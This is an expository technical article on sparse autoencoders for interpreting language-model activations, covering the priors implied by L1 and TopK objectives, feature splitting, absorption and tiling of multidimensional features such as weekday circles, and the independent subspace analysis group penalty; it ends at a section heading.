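# Dictionary learning with structured priors: group-sparse, subspace and temporal sparse autoencoders

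## Sparse autoencoders and the assumption of independent features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model, to break those states into parts a person can interpret. At each layer, a language model computes a long vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token (a word or a piece of one). The SAE rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a long list, called the dictionary. Training determines both the dictionary and the rule for choosing vectors from it. The general approach, called dictionary learning, predates language models.

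A standard SAE assumes that dictionary entries are unrelated to each other and that each token is unrelated to the tokens around it. Assumptions like these about how the weights are distributed are called priors, and neither is obviously right for language. Group-sparse and subspace autoencoders drop the first by letting several entries act as a unit, while temporal autoencoders drop the second by using token order.

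Researchers turned to dictionaries because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. A common explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents many more features (properties of the input) than its activations have dimensions. The features' directions then cannot all be perpendicular, only nearly so, and each neuron is involved in representing many features. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that this remains a hypothesis, since neurons with mixed responses can also arise when features do not outnumber neurons. SAEs also depend on a second hypothesis, that each feature corresponds to one direction in activation space and that these directions add together.

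Sparse dictionaries came out of research on natural images and the visual cortex in the 1990s. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied an SAE to a one-layer language model, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) described a similar procedure for several kinds of layer. The method's reputation has since become mixed. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept that simple baselines beat SAEs at detecting or steering a concept the researcher has already named, but argue that SAEs are instead useful for finding concepts nobody thought to specify. If that is right, how a dictionary divides a representation matters a good deal, because the researcher has no list of correct answers to check it against.

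### The objective

Write $x$ for an activation with $d$ entries and $z$ for its code, a vector of $M$ entries, where $M$ is usually several times $d$. The encoder computes the code and the decoder turns it back into an activation:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry $z_i$ is a latent, and the matching column of $D$ is its decoder direction, the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction. Older dictionary methods search for a good code afresh for every input. The encoder of an SAE produces one in a single step, which makes the method affordable on the activations of a large model. The standard loss is

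$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} |z_i| .$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, pushes latents towards zero, and $\lambda$ controls its strength. Researchers would prefer to penalise the number of nonzero latents (the L0 norm), but gradient descent can't minimise that count directly because its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Decoder directions usually have a fixed length of one. Without that constraint, training could shrink every latent and lengthen the decoder directions to compensate, which would lower the penalty without making the code any sparser.

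The L1 penalty also makes latents too small. If a single latent's feature is present in amount $a$, minimising $(a-z)^2+\lambda z$ gives $z = a-\lambda/2$, even when the feature is perfectly identified. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) avoids this shrinkage with the TopK rule, which keeps the $k$ largest latents and sets the rest to zero, so the loss is reconstruction error alone. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) apply the limit to a batch of activations at once, so that some tokens can use more latents than others. They report better reconstruction than TopK on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. According to Barez and colleagues, the L1 version is now mainly a baseline. It still gives the clearest view of what a plain SAE assumes, because its prior can be written down exactly.

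### The prior inside the penalty

Suppose that an activation arises as $x = Dz$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in each coordinate, leaving out the bias terms. Suppose also that each latent follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and fairly heavy tails, and that the latents are independent of one another. The density of the whole code is then a product:

$$p(z)=\prod_{i=1}^{M}\frac{1}{2b}\,e^{-|z_i|/b}, \qquad -\log p(z)=\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{M}|z_i| + M\log 2b .$$

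The Gaussian noise contributes $\lVert x-Dz\rVert_2^2/2\sigma^2$ to the negative log probability. Adding the Laplace prior's term, $\lVert z\rVert_1/b$, and multiplying the sum by $2\sigma^2$ gives the SAE loss, up to a constant, with $\lambda = 2\sigma^2/b$. Minimising the loss over codes therefore means finding the most probable code under a prior of independent Laplace latents. (ReLU rules out negative values, so only the positive half of each Laplace density applies, which changes only the constant.) *Priors in Time* (2025) also interprets the L1 penalty as a prior of independent and identically distributed Laplace latents.

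A product of densities becomes a sum of penalties, so the penalty for activating one latent never depends on which others are active. Two latents that always fire together because they jointly describe one thing receive no reduction in penalty. The latents of a trained SAE can still be strongly correlated where the data require it, because the prior favours independence without enforcing it. The prior matters when several dictionaries reconstruct the activations about equally well, since the penalty then determines which one is preferred.

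TopK has no penalty that implies a probability density. Its latents are not strictly independent, because at most $k$ can be active at once. But TopK treats all sets of $k$ latents the same, so it carries no information about which latents belong together.

The assumption that positions are independent comes from the training objective. Peng and colleagues write that researchers train SAEs on a model's representations of individual tokens. The total loss is a sum with one term per token, so token order does not affect it. Shuffling the tokens of a corpus, which is common practice, therefore discards nothing that the objective could have used. *Priors in Time* describes this assumption as treating the codes at successive positions as independent draws from one distribution. The activations contain context because the language model's attention layers have already mixed in information from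 earlier tokens. The objective still treats the codes as unrelated, even though a French paragraph, for example, remains in French from one token to the next.

### Splitting and absorption

Two well-known defects of SAE dictionaries are relevant to the first assumption. One is feature splitting, in which a single feature is spread over several latents, usually as the dictionary grows. When Bricken and colleagues widened their dictionary from 512 latents to over 131,000, a single latent for base64 text (binary data written as letters and digits) was replaced by three narrower ones. Narrower latents can be useful, but they can also leave a researcher with fragments of something the model handles as a whole.

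*A is for Absorption* (2024) measures splitting by training a classifier to detect a word's first letter from only $k$ latents. If accuracy jumps when $k$ goes from one to two, the feature for that letter has probably split. In Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, these jumps were more common in SAEs with sparser codes.

Absorption is the failure of a general latent to fire when a more specific latent already represents its feature. A latent for "starts with S" may not fire on the token "short", while a latent for that word fires and supplies the "starts with S" direction as well. This lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose the two features have perpendicular directions of length one and are both present at strength 1. Two separate latents incur an L1 penalty of 2. A single latent pointing halfway between them needs a strength of only $\sqrt{2}\approx 1.41$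 to reconstruct the same vector, and under TopK it counts as one active latent instead of two. One latent can stand in for both because "short" always starts with S, a dependence that an independent prior leaves out. *A is for Absorption* found higher rates of absorption in wider and sparser SAEs, so a larger dictionary does not fix the problem.

### Features that need more than one direction

In both of those cases, each feature could still have had its own direction. The problem is harder if some features do not fit on a single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) defined this idea and tested it on language models in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*.

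They define a feature as a function $f$ that assigns a point in $d_f$-dimensional space to each input in some subset, the inputs on which the feature is active. A feature with two or more dimensions is reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates divides them into two parts, $a$ and $b$, that meet either of two conditions:

- The parts are statistically independent, $p(a,b)=p(a)\,p(b)$. Latitude and longitude might be an example: they occur together, but each could be a feature in its own right.
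- The distribution is a mixture of two that do not overlap, one of which has fewer dimensions because $b$ is fixed at zero there. A code for dog breeds with one axis per breed behaves like this, since no two breeds are active at once.

If no rotation and shift achieves either, the feature is irreducible. Below, "multidimensional feature" means an irreducible one. The standard example is the days of the week arranged on a circle. Along any pair of perpendicular axes, knowing one coordinate of a point on a circle leaves at most two possible values for the other, so the coordinates are never independent.

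Because real activations are noisy, Engels and colleagues replace the two conditions with scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between $a$ and $b$ over all rotations, $S(f)=\min I(a;b)$. The mixture index $M_\epsilon(f)$ is the largest share of points that falls inside a narrow band around any one line (or plane, in higher dimensions). An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index. Weekdays are an imperfect example. If the seven days form tight clusters of equal size, the mixture index is at least 2/7, because a band around the line through two clusters contains all of their points.

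The definition leads to a revised superposition hypothesis, $x=\sum_i V_i f_i$, in which each $f_i$ is a low-dimensional irreducible feature and each matrix $V_i$ maps it into its own small subspace, nearly perpendicular to the others. A plain SAE corresponds to the special case where every subspace is a line.

### The weekday and month experiments

A circle in a plot of activations could be a by-product that the model never uses. To test this, Engels and colleagues ran three models on prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is", covering every combination of starting point and duration. They counted an answer as correct if the right day or month scored highest among the valid options.

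| Model | Weekdays correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 also has circular representations of days and months but does no better than chance at the arithmetic, so a circle in the activations does not prove that the model can calculate with it. The interventions used the other two models, which are unreliable at weekday arithmetic. Mistral, for example, missed all seven prompts that asked for the day seven days later.

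The intervention changes the activation at the token that names the starting day. The researchers first reduced the activations at a given layer to their five directions of greatest variance. They then fitted a linear map from these five dimensions to a plane in which day number $\alpha$ lies at $(\cos(2\pi\alpha/7), \sin(2\pi\alpha/7))$, with 12 in place of 7 for months. They moved the activation to a different day's point in that plane and set everything outside the plane to its average over all prompts. If the model computes with the circle, its answer should change to match the substituted day. They measured this change as the score of the original answer minus the score of the new one, over 294 substitutions for weekdays and 1,584 for months.

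In the early layers of both models, changing only the part of the activation in the plane worked almost as well as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the other day, and usually better than replacing all five directions. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where attention copies the information to the final token of the prompt. In another test on Mistral, the researchers placed the activation at points off the circle, varying the angle and the distance from the centre. The model's answer changed with the angle, which is hard to explain if the model only recognises seven separate points.

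A second experiment partly addresses the concern that the researchers imposed the circle by fitting the plane to labels already arranged in one. They clustered the latents of an SAE trained on layer 8 of Mistral, without using weekday labels, and fitted the circle inside a plane found this way. The average score difference at layer 8 was −2.01, against −2.58 for the plane fitted directly (a more negative number means a stronger shift towards the new answer). Applied unchanged at layer 6, the SAE's plane still gave −2.32, while the directly fitted one gave 0.029, which is no effect. This check covers one task in one model, but it suggests that the plane is part of the model's own representation.

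Continuity is the remaining weak point, given how seven isolated clusters score on the mixture index. The evidence for it here is a plot of layer 30 of Mistral, in which phrases such as "very late on Monday" fall between Monday and Tuesday. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) have since added an intervention in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* They gradually moved activations in Llama 3.1 8B from the average position of one weekday to that of the next, and the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly. They also found curved arrangements for ages, temperatures and colours.

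An early version of the paper by Engels and colleagues started a discussion about whether multi-dimensional features count as non-linear. Engels and colleagues now say that the features are linear in one sense, since each lies in a flat subspace, and that they claim only that the subspace has more than one dimension. Barez and colleagues count the result as part of the evidence against the strong claim that every concept has a single direction, but not against the weaker claim that some do. Engels and colleagues had clustered latents by the similarity of their decoder directions, but in tests by Bhalla and colleagues, this similarity failed to show which latents belonged to the same feature.

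Researchers don't yet know how common multidimensional features are. The original search found three clearly interpretable circles in GPT-2 and two in Mistral. Engels and colleagues could not tell whether it found so few because such features are rare, because most have more than two dimensions, or because their method was too weak. How common these features are affects how much a structured prior could improve on a plain SAE.

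Such a prior can relax either assumption without changing the reconstruction term. Dropping independence between latents requires a penalty or selection rule that acts on groups, so that the directions spanning the weekday plane activate together and count once toward sparsity. The objective or encoder must connect the code at one token with the codes at others to drop independence between positions, and the tokens must then stay in order.

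## How a plain sparse autoencoder splits a multidimensional feature

A plain SAE could represent the weekday circle with two perpendicular decoder directions, which span the plane containing the circle. It could also place many directions around the circle and use whichever is closest to the current day, which is called tiling. Both can give low reconstruction error. Which one training produces depends on how many latents can be active at once and how much the sparsity penalty adds to the loss for each active latent.

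### Covering a circle

Suppose that activations lie on a circle of radius $t$ and that only one latent can fire per input. Let its value be positive or negative, so that each decoder direction provides a whole line through the centre. A point at angle $\varphi$ from the line is $t\sin\varphi$ away from it, so the error stays within $e$ only if $\varphi \le \arcsin(e/t)$. Each line therefore covers two opposite arcs of width $2\arcsin(e/t)$. The whole circle measures $2\pi$, so the number of directions needed is

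$$N = \frac{\pi}{2\arcsin(e/t)},$$

rounded up. An error of 10% of the radius takes 16 directions, and an error of 1% takes 158. ReLU latents cannot be negative, so each covers only one arc, and the numbers rise to 32 and 315.

If two latents can be active together, two directions reconstruct every point exactly. With ReLU, four latents are enough, one for each end of each axis. The large numbers of directions are needed only because one latent can be active at a time. In the 16-direction solution, a researcher would find 16 latents that each respond to a narrow range of angles, with a cosine of 0.98 between neighbouring decoder directions, and could not identify the circle from any single latent.

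### More dimensions

The same calculation extends to features of any dimension, as Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, show. Take a feature of dimension $d_f$ whose activations fill a sphere of radius $t$ in its subspace, or at least a patch of that sphere. Let $k$ be the number of latents that can fire for this one feature on a given input. If $k$ is smaller than $d_f$, bringing every point within $e$ requires

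$$N \ge C\left(\frac{t}{e}\right)^{(d_f-k)/k}$$

decoder directions, where $C$ depends on $d_f$, $k$ and the size of the patch but not on the error.

The proof compares areas. Any $k$ directions span a subspace of at most $k$ dimensions, and the points of the sphere within $e$ of that subspace form a thin band. A point can move away from the subspace in $d_f-k$ perpendicular directions, so the band's area is at most proportional to $(e/t)^{d_f-k}$. There are at most $kN^k$ ways to choose up to $k$ of the $N$ directions. Together the bands must cover the patch, so $N^k$ must be at least proportional to $(t/e)^{d_f-k}$, and taking the $k$-th root gives the bound.

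When $k$ reaches $d_f$, no perpendicular directions remain, so the band covers the whole sphere and a basis of $d_f$ directions reconstructs every point exactly.

For the circle with one active latent, the exponent is 1, so reducing the error tenfold takes ten times as many directions, as in the step from 16 to 158. For a six-dimensional feature with one active latent, the exponent is 5, so the same reduction takes 100,000 times as many. With three active latents, the six-dimensional feature needs 10 times as many, and with five it needs about 1.6 times as many.

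A typical SAE limits or penalises the total number of active latents, and training determines $k$, the number that each feature gets. Dalili and Mahdavi examined $k=1$ for words about time in GPT-2 Small, where ten dimensions accounted for 90% of the variance in an SAE's reconstruction of them. When they allowed only one decoder direction per input, the largest error fell slowly as they added directions to choose from. With ten dimensions, the number of directions needed grows as the inverse ninth power of the error, so halving the error would take roughly 500 times as many. No SAE could be that large, so several latents must fire together on a feature like this one.

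The bound also weakens when other features are present. With $s$ active features, a largest cosine of $\mu$ between directions from different features, and noise of size $\eta$, $e$ becomes $e+\mu s t+\eta$. With 20 active features and cosines of up to 0.05, the added error already equals the radius, and the bound no longer restricts anything.

### Why the L1 penalty rewards an extra direction

Dalili and Mahdavi's second argument explains why training with an L1 penalty would keep $k$ small when a basis is available, which the covering bound does not explain. They start from a decoder that already has the right basis and show that adding a direction inside the same subspace lowers the loss.

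Activations are spread evenly over a sphere of radius $t$ in the feature's subspace, and the decoder directions $v_1,\dots,v_{d_f}$ are perpendicular and of length one. For each activation, the code is the one that minimises $\tfrac12\lVert x-Dz\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$, and latents may be negative. The factor of ½ means that the penalty shrinks each active latent by $\lambda$ instead of $\lambda/2$. The argument then has four steps:

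1. Because the directions are perpendicular, each latent has its own separate optimum. If $x_i$ is the coordinate of the activation along $v_i$, the best latent is $x_i$ moved towards zero by $\lambda$, or zero if $|x_i|\le\lambda$.
2. When every latent is active, the reconstruction therefore falls short by $\lambda$ along each direction. The residual is $r=\lambda\sum_i \mathrm{sign}(x_i)\,v_i$, and its length is $\lambda\sqrt{d_f}$.
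3. Now add a decoder direction $w$ of length one in the same subspace. Raising its latent from zero reduces the reconstruction term at a rate of $w\cdot r$ and increases the penalty at a rate of $\lambda$. If the nonzero coordinates of $w$ have the same signs as those of the activation, $w\cdot r=\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1$. The sum of absolute coordinates $\lVert w\rVert_1$ exceeds 1 for every unit vector except the basis vectors and their opposites, so the gain is larger than the added penalty.
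4. With the other latents held fixed, the best value for the new one is $\lambda(\lVert w\rVert_1-1)$, which lowers the loss by $\tfrac12\lambda^2(\lVert w\rVert_1-1)^2$. On other inputs the new latent can stay at zero, where it does no harm, so the average loss falls.

The argument requires $\lambda<t/\sqrt{d_f}$, which guarantees that some activations have every coordinate above $\lambda$. The new direction helps only by lowering the code's sparsity penalty, since the decoder could already represent the same vectors without it.

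For example, on a circle of radius 1, an activation at 45° to both axes has both coordinates equal to 0.707. With a penalty of $\lambda=0.1$, the two basis latents shrink to 0.607 and the loss is 0.131. Adding a latent at 45° while keeping the basis latents at 0.607 lowers the loss by less than 0.001. If all the latents can change, the basis latents switch off, the new latent takes the value 0.9, and the loss drops to 0.095. The saving guaranteed in step 4 is therefore far below what the extra direction can achieve. Absorption lowers the penalty in the same way.

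Each further direction reduces the sum of the latents' values by less. To reconstruct points on a circle of radius 1 exactly, four ReLU latents along the axes need values that add up to 1.27 on average. With eight evenly spaced latents the average sum is 1.05, and with 24 it is 1.006. It cannot fall below 1, however many latents are used. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) reports a similar pattern in ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty on points from a circle. As latents were added, each fired on a shorter arc and the loss fell slightly, levelling off only after the circle had taken up dozens of latents.

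Dalili and Mahdavi also consider a dictionary of fixed width that contains the basis and spare copies of its vectors. Rotating one copy by any small angle towards the middle of the basis lowers the loss, so this dictionary is not a local minimum of the loss.

They concede two limits to the L1 argument. It assumes the best possible code for every activation, whereas an SAE's encoder computes its code in a single step and may not find the best one. It also does not prove that TopK training must produce a fragmented dictionary, because TopK avoids shrinkage and so removes the residual in step 2. The proof also shows only that a basis can be improved, not that training ends in a fine tiling. The first version of the paper included the stronger claim that the L1 objective drives any trained dictionary towards exponentially many directions, but the current version does not.

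### What happens under TopK

With TopK, splitting must have another cause, and the obvious candidate is the limit on active latents, which all features share. Dalili and Mahdavi tested this on 768-dimensional synthetic activations, each the sum of four features drawn from a set of 256, plus a little noise. The features had between 1 and 16 dimensions. They trained TopK SAEs with 4,096 latents, allowing 64 or 32 to be active, and counted how many latents supplied 90% of each feature's reconstruction. The table gives these counts and the share of variance the SAE explained within each feature's subspace.

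| Feature dimension | Latents used (64 active) | Latents used (32 active) | Variance explained (64 active) | Variance explained (32 active) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| 4 | 8.1 | 8.0 | 98.1% | 98.5% |
| 8 | 17.9 | 15.0 | 96.6% | 96.7% |
| 12 | 25.9 | 22.7 | 94.6% | 94.3% |
| 16 | 31.8 | 646.8 | 92.6% | 47.1% |

With 64 active latents, the SAE used about two latents per dimension at every size, as a basis requires when latents cannot be negative. Halving the number of active latents changed little up to 12 dimensions, but at 16 dimensions the SAE used almost 650 latents, which together explained less than half of the variance. Splitting under TopK was therefore abrupt in this test and affected only the largest features.

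In another synthetic test, they trained SAEs with 256 latents on a single circle, sphere or helix. The TopK and BatchTopK versions kept four latents active, more than the two or three dimensions of the shape, yet individual latents still specialised in small regions. One difference between the tests is that the first had an average of 16 latents per feature, while the second had 256 for one shape. A TopK SAE may therefore tile either when too few latents can be active or when it has many more in total than it needs, although neither test isolates the second cause.

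Dalili and Mahdavi examined published L1-trained SAEs for GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B. They grouped the decoder directions into clusters, then divided the number of directions in each cluster by the number of dimensions that held 80% of its variance. The median ratio was 2.18 for GPT-2 and 1.67 for Mistral. The typical cluster therefore has more directions than dimensions, but the excess is modest. The 80% cutoff also lowers the dimension count, which raises the ratio even without tiling.

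### Global capture and local tiling

Bhalla and colleagues describe the same choice in terms of manifolds, low-dimensional curved shapes, such as circles and helices, along which a model arranges the values of a concept. An SAE captures a manifold globally if one fixed set of latents reconstructs every point on it to within a chosen error, and the set has no more latents than the subspace containing the manifold has dimensions. That subspace can have more dimensions than the manifold itself. For example, one number locates a point on a helix, but reconstructing the helix takes three directions.

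They prove that capture is possible under three conditions:

- The dictionary contains $k$ decoder directions that exactly span the manifold's $k$-dimensional subspace.
- The cosine between any two directions in the dictionary, ignoring its sign, is below $1/(2k-1)$. That is 1/3 for a circle and 1/5 for a helix.
- The SAE reconstructs points on the manifold with low error.

The guarantee applies to an idealised encoder that finds each code by orthogonal matching pursuit, not to a trained encoder. This procedure repeatedly picks the decoder direction that best fits the unexplained part of the activation, then refits the values of all the chosen latents. Under the three conditions, it recovers the right set of latents, with an error about the same size as the SAE's own. It also allows negative values. A ReLU SAE would need an opposite direction to represent these, and a pair of opposite directions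 violates the condition on cosines.

That condition also excludes tiling, since neighbours in the 16-direction cover of a circle have a cosine of 0.98. The theorem therefore shows that a dictionary with a basis and nothing close to it can capture the manifold, but not that training produces such a dictionary. Dalili and Mahdavi's argument, which is compatible with the theorem, suggests that training with an L1 penalty may not.

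When capture fails, Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two kinds of tiling. In shattering, each latent fires on its own patch of the manifold and another replaces it at the boundary, so a larger manifold needs more latents. In dilution, several latents fire at every point, and the active set changes gradually along the manifold. The total number of latents is then much larger than the dimension of the subspace, often by a factor of ten. Bhalla and colleagues consider dilution worse for interpretation because the latents neither form a compact basis nor divide the manifold cleanly.

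To see when each outcome occurs, they built 128-dimensional synthetic activations from 48 known manifolds of eight types, including circles, spheres, tori and helices. Each activation was the sum of points from four manifolds. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents, allowing between 3 and 25 to be active per input, then measured how well a few selected latents could reconstruct each manifold's contribution. SAEs with the fewest active latents shattered the manifolds, those with an intermediate number captured them best, and those with many led to dilution.

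The best limit is less clear. Bhalla and colleagues put it at about four active latents, but four manifolds with an average of 2.6 dimensions should need about ten. When they instead looked at which latents tended to fire together, the groups were cleanest with about 8 to 16 active, a range that includes the expected ten. Raising the limit does not reliably prevent splitting. It gives each feature enough latents for a basis, but beyond a certain point the SAE also activates redundant ones.

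To test a real model, Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using activations from 500 million tokens. The SAEs had 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and most had between 64 and 256 active per token. They were of five types: L1, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU (which gives each latent its own firing threshold) and Matryoshka (which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size). For manifolds such as ages, temperatures, colours and years, they added latents one at a time, choosing the most useful at each step. On average across manifolds and SAE types, the reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents passed the dimension of the subspace, then levelled off. They conclude that these SAEs are in the diluted regime.

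On the manifold of calendar years, most SAEs had latents for the last digit, which fired once every ten years, and other latents that carried information about the decade. Around the weekday circle, different latents dominated near different days. Together, the latents still preserved the overall shape. Individual latents matched poorly across SAEs, but on any given manifold the SAEs' codes agreed closely. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this could explain why two training runs on the same data find different latents. It could also explain why steering a model with a single latent is unreliable, since moving along one direction soon leaves the curve.

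Because the sample includes TopK and its variants, L1 shrinkage cannot fully explain dilution. But some of the extra latents may describe properties that the model uses separately, rather than fragments of the manifold. For example, the activation for a year also has to represent its digits, and a latent for years ending in 7 might describe such a property. The measurement counts these latents towards the size of the manifold's representation, so it probably overstates the splitting somewhat.

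### Whether tiling displaces rarer features

Tiling would be a more serious problem if it left fewer latents for other features. Researchers often widen an SAE to find rarer features, but the new latents might instead divide common manifolds more finely. Michaud and colleagues analyse this risk with a model that Ari Brill developed in 2024 to describe how neural networks allocate capacity.

They assume that each latent serves one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. Absorption violates the first assumption and superposition the second, as they acknowledge, but together they reduce training to a budgeting problem. If feature $i$ is present on a fraction $p_i$ of inputs and has $n_i$ latents, an SAE with $N$ latents minimises

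$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i n_i = N,$$

where $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on that feature when it is present. A feature that is simply on or off needs one latent and gains nothing from a second. If all features were like that, the best SAE would give one latent to each of the $N$ most common, and every new latent would find a new feature.

A sparse autoencoder can keep reducing its loss on a manifold by assigning it more latents. Suppose that the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is $p_i\propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that the loss on each feature falls as $n_i^{-\beta}$, where $n_i$ is the number of latents assigned to it. At the optimum, an extra latent reduces the total loss by the same amount whichever feature receives it, so $n_i\propto i^{-\gamma}$ with $\gamma=(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)$. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the gains from tiling diminish quickly,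 and the number of features found grows in proportion to the total number of latents, $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, common manifolds keep receiving many of the added latents, and the number of features found grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.05$, an autoencoder with ten times as many latents finds only about five times as many features.

A single manifold can use up most of an SAE's latents. In a simulation, Michaud and colleagues made the most common feature a manifold and all the others on-or-off features, with $\alpha=0.5$. When $\beta$ was much smaller than $\alpha$, an SAE with 100 million latents used about 97 million of them on the manifold and found only 3 million features.

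Whether this happens in practice depends on $\beta$, which Michaud and colleagues estimated by training ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on synthetic spheres. On hollow spheres, where every point is the same distance from the centre, the loss fell gradually as latents were added. For the higher-dimensional spheres, it did not plateau up to at least 10,000 latents, and $\beta$ was about 0.05 for six to eight dimensions. When the distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs no longer tiled the spheres. The loss levelled off at about $2d_f$ latents, enough for a basis with a positive and a negative latent on each axis. JumpReLU SAEs behaved the same way. Michaud and colleagues think varying distances are more realistic because features can vary in strength. This is probably their best argument that manifolds do not harm scaling.

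The result seems to conflict with the L1 argument, since an extra direction lowers the optimal code's loss at any distance above a minimum. The encoder is probably the reason. A ReLU latent fires when the activation passes a fixed threshold along one direction. The same threshold picks out a wider arc on a larger circle, so when the radius varies, the latent cannot be confined to one narrow range of angles. A one-step encoder therefore cannot compute the optimal codes. A TopK encoder selects latents by comparing them with each other, and making an activation longer hardly affects which ones it selects. Bhalla and colleagues found that their TopK SAEs divided the space around the weekday manifold by angle, while their L1 SAEs divided it with straight boundaries. Varying distances might therefore not stop a TopK SAE from tiling, but Michaud and colleagues did not test one.

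The evidence on $\alpha$ is weaker. Michaud and colleagues sorted the latents of two Gemma Scope SAEs by how often they fired and measured slopes of −0.74 and −0.57 on logarithmic axes, from which they infer an $\alpha$ of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But in their own formula the slope is $-(1+\alpha)$, so these values would make $\alpha$ negative and put the SAEs in the harmless regime. Michaud and colleagues also warn that absorption and tiling change how often latents fire, so on either reading the slopes are weak evidence about the features themselves. More speculatively, they use exponents from language model scaling laws to estimate an $\alpha$ between 0.07 and 0.34. Even that range lies above the $\beta$ of 0.05 for hollow spheres, so the answer depends mainly on whether real manifolds are hollow, which they leave open.

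Michaud and colleagues also looked for tiling in real SAEs by checking for latents with nearly parallel decoder directions, which latents packed closely along a manifold should have. In Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, few latents had such a close neighbour, though some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. In the one SAE where they examined these pairs, the neighbour never fired in over 250 million tokens, so the pairs were not tiling anything. Many of the latents that did fire responded to single digits or letters, and the researchers wonder whether the SAE had started to tile a manifold earlier in training. An L1 SAE on the vision model Inception-v1 had a larger share of near-parallel directions, but these could be duplicates, which the L1 penalty does little to discourage.

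Latents have near-parallel directions only when they tile a manifold very finely. For example, if eight latents are spaced evenly around a circle, neighbours have a cosine similarity of just 0.71. The Gemma Scope result is therefore evidence against tens of thousands of latents being packed onto one low-dimensional manifold, but it is compatible with the coarser, overlapping arrangement that Bhalla and colleagues found in Llama.

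## Independent subspace analysis and the group penalty

A sparse autoencoder is less likely to tile a feature if the penalty applies once to the feature's whole subspace instead of separately to each latent. This penalty follows from independent subspace analysis (ISA), a statistical model that researchers at Helsinki University of Technology developed around 2000 to explain how cells in the visual cortex respond to images. ISA relaxes one assumption of the older independent component analysis (ICA).

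### From components to subspaces

ICA treats each observation $x$, such as the pixel values of a small image patch, as a mixture $x=As$ of hidden components $s_1,\dots,s_n$. It assumes that the components are independent of one another and do not follow a Gaussian distribution. The task is to find the inverse matrix $W=A^{-1}$, whose rows $w_i$ recover the components as $s_i=w_i^\top x$. For $T$ observations and a component density $p$, the log-likelihood is

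$$\log L(W)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i^\top x_t)+T\log\lvert\det W\rvert .$$

If the density peaks at zero, the first term favours components that are usually close to zero. The determinant keeps $W$ from shrinking to zero, which would put every component at the peak. The components must be non-Gaussian because a Gaussian cloud with equal variance in all directions looks the same from every angle, so no set of axes fits the data better than another.

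The components that ICA finds in real data often remain dependent. Hyvärinen, Hoyer and Inki (2001), in *Topographic Independent Component Analysis*, describe a common pattern in which two components share a random scale $r$, so that $s_1=r\,n_1$ and $s_2=r\,n_2$, where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are independent with mean zero and variance one. The components are uncorrelated, and knowing one does not help to predict the sign of the other. But the covariance of their squares equals the variance of $r^2$, so the two tend to be large at the same time. A circular feature can produce the same pattern. If its activations lie evenly around a circle on inputs where it is present, and at zero otherwise, the squares of its two coordinates are positively correlated as long as it is present on fewer than half of the inputs.

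Hyvärinen and Hoyer (2000), in *Emergence of Phase- and Shift-Invariant Features by Decomposition of Natural Images*, made this dependence part of the model. ISA divides the components into groups of two, three or more. Components in different groups are still independent, but those in the same group may depend on each other. The density of a group depends only on the length of its vector of components, so it is the same in every direction. If $S_q$ is the set of components in group $q$, the log-likelihood becomes

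$$\log L(W)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{q}G\Big(\sum_{i\in S_q}(w_i^\top x_t)^2\Big)+T\log\lvert\det W\rvert,$$

where $G(y)$ is the log density of a group whose squared components add up to $y$. With one component per group, this is ICA again.

On natural images, ICA learns filters that each respond to an edge or stripe at a particular place and angle, much like the simple cells of the visual cortex. Hyvärinen and Hoyer found that the lengths computed by ISA behave more like complex cells, which respond to a stripe of the right orientation even if it shifts slightly. For example, if two filters match the same stripes a quarter of a cycle apart, then stripes with contrast $a$ and phase $\varphi$ produce the responses $a\cos\varphi$ and $a\sin\varphi$. Shifting the stripes moves this pair of responses around a circle, but its length stays at $a$, so the length indicates that the stripes are present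 and the angle gives their position.

The model assumes only that lengths are independent across groups, and it learns this invariance within each group from the images. Hyvärinen and Hoyer could also compare the result with cells that neuroscientists had already studied.

### The group lasso

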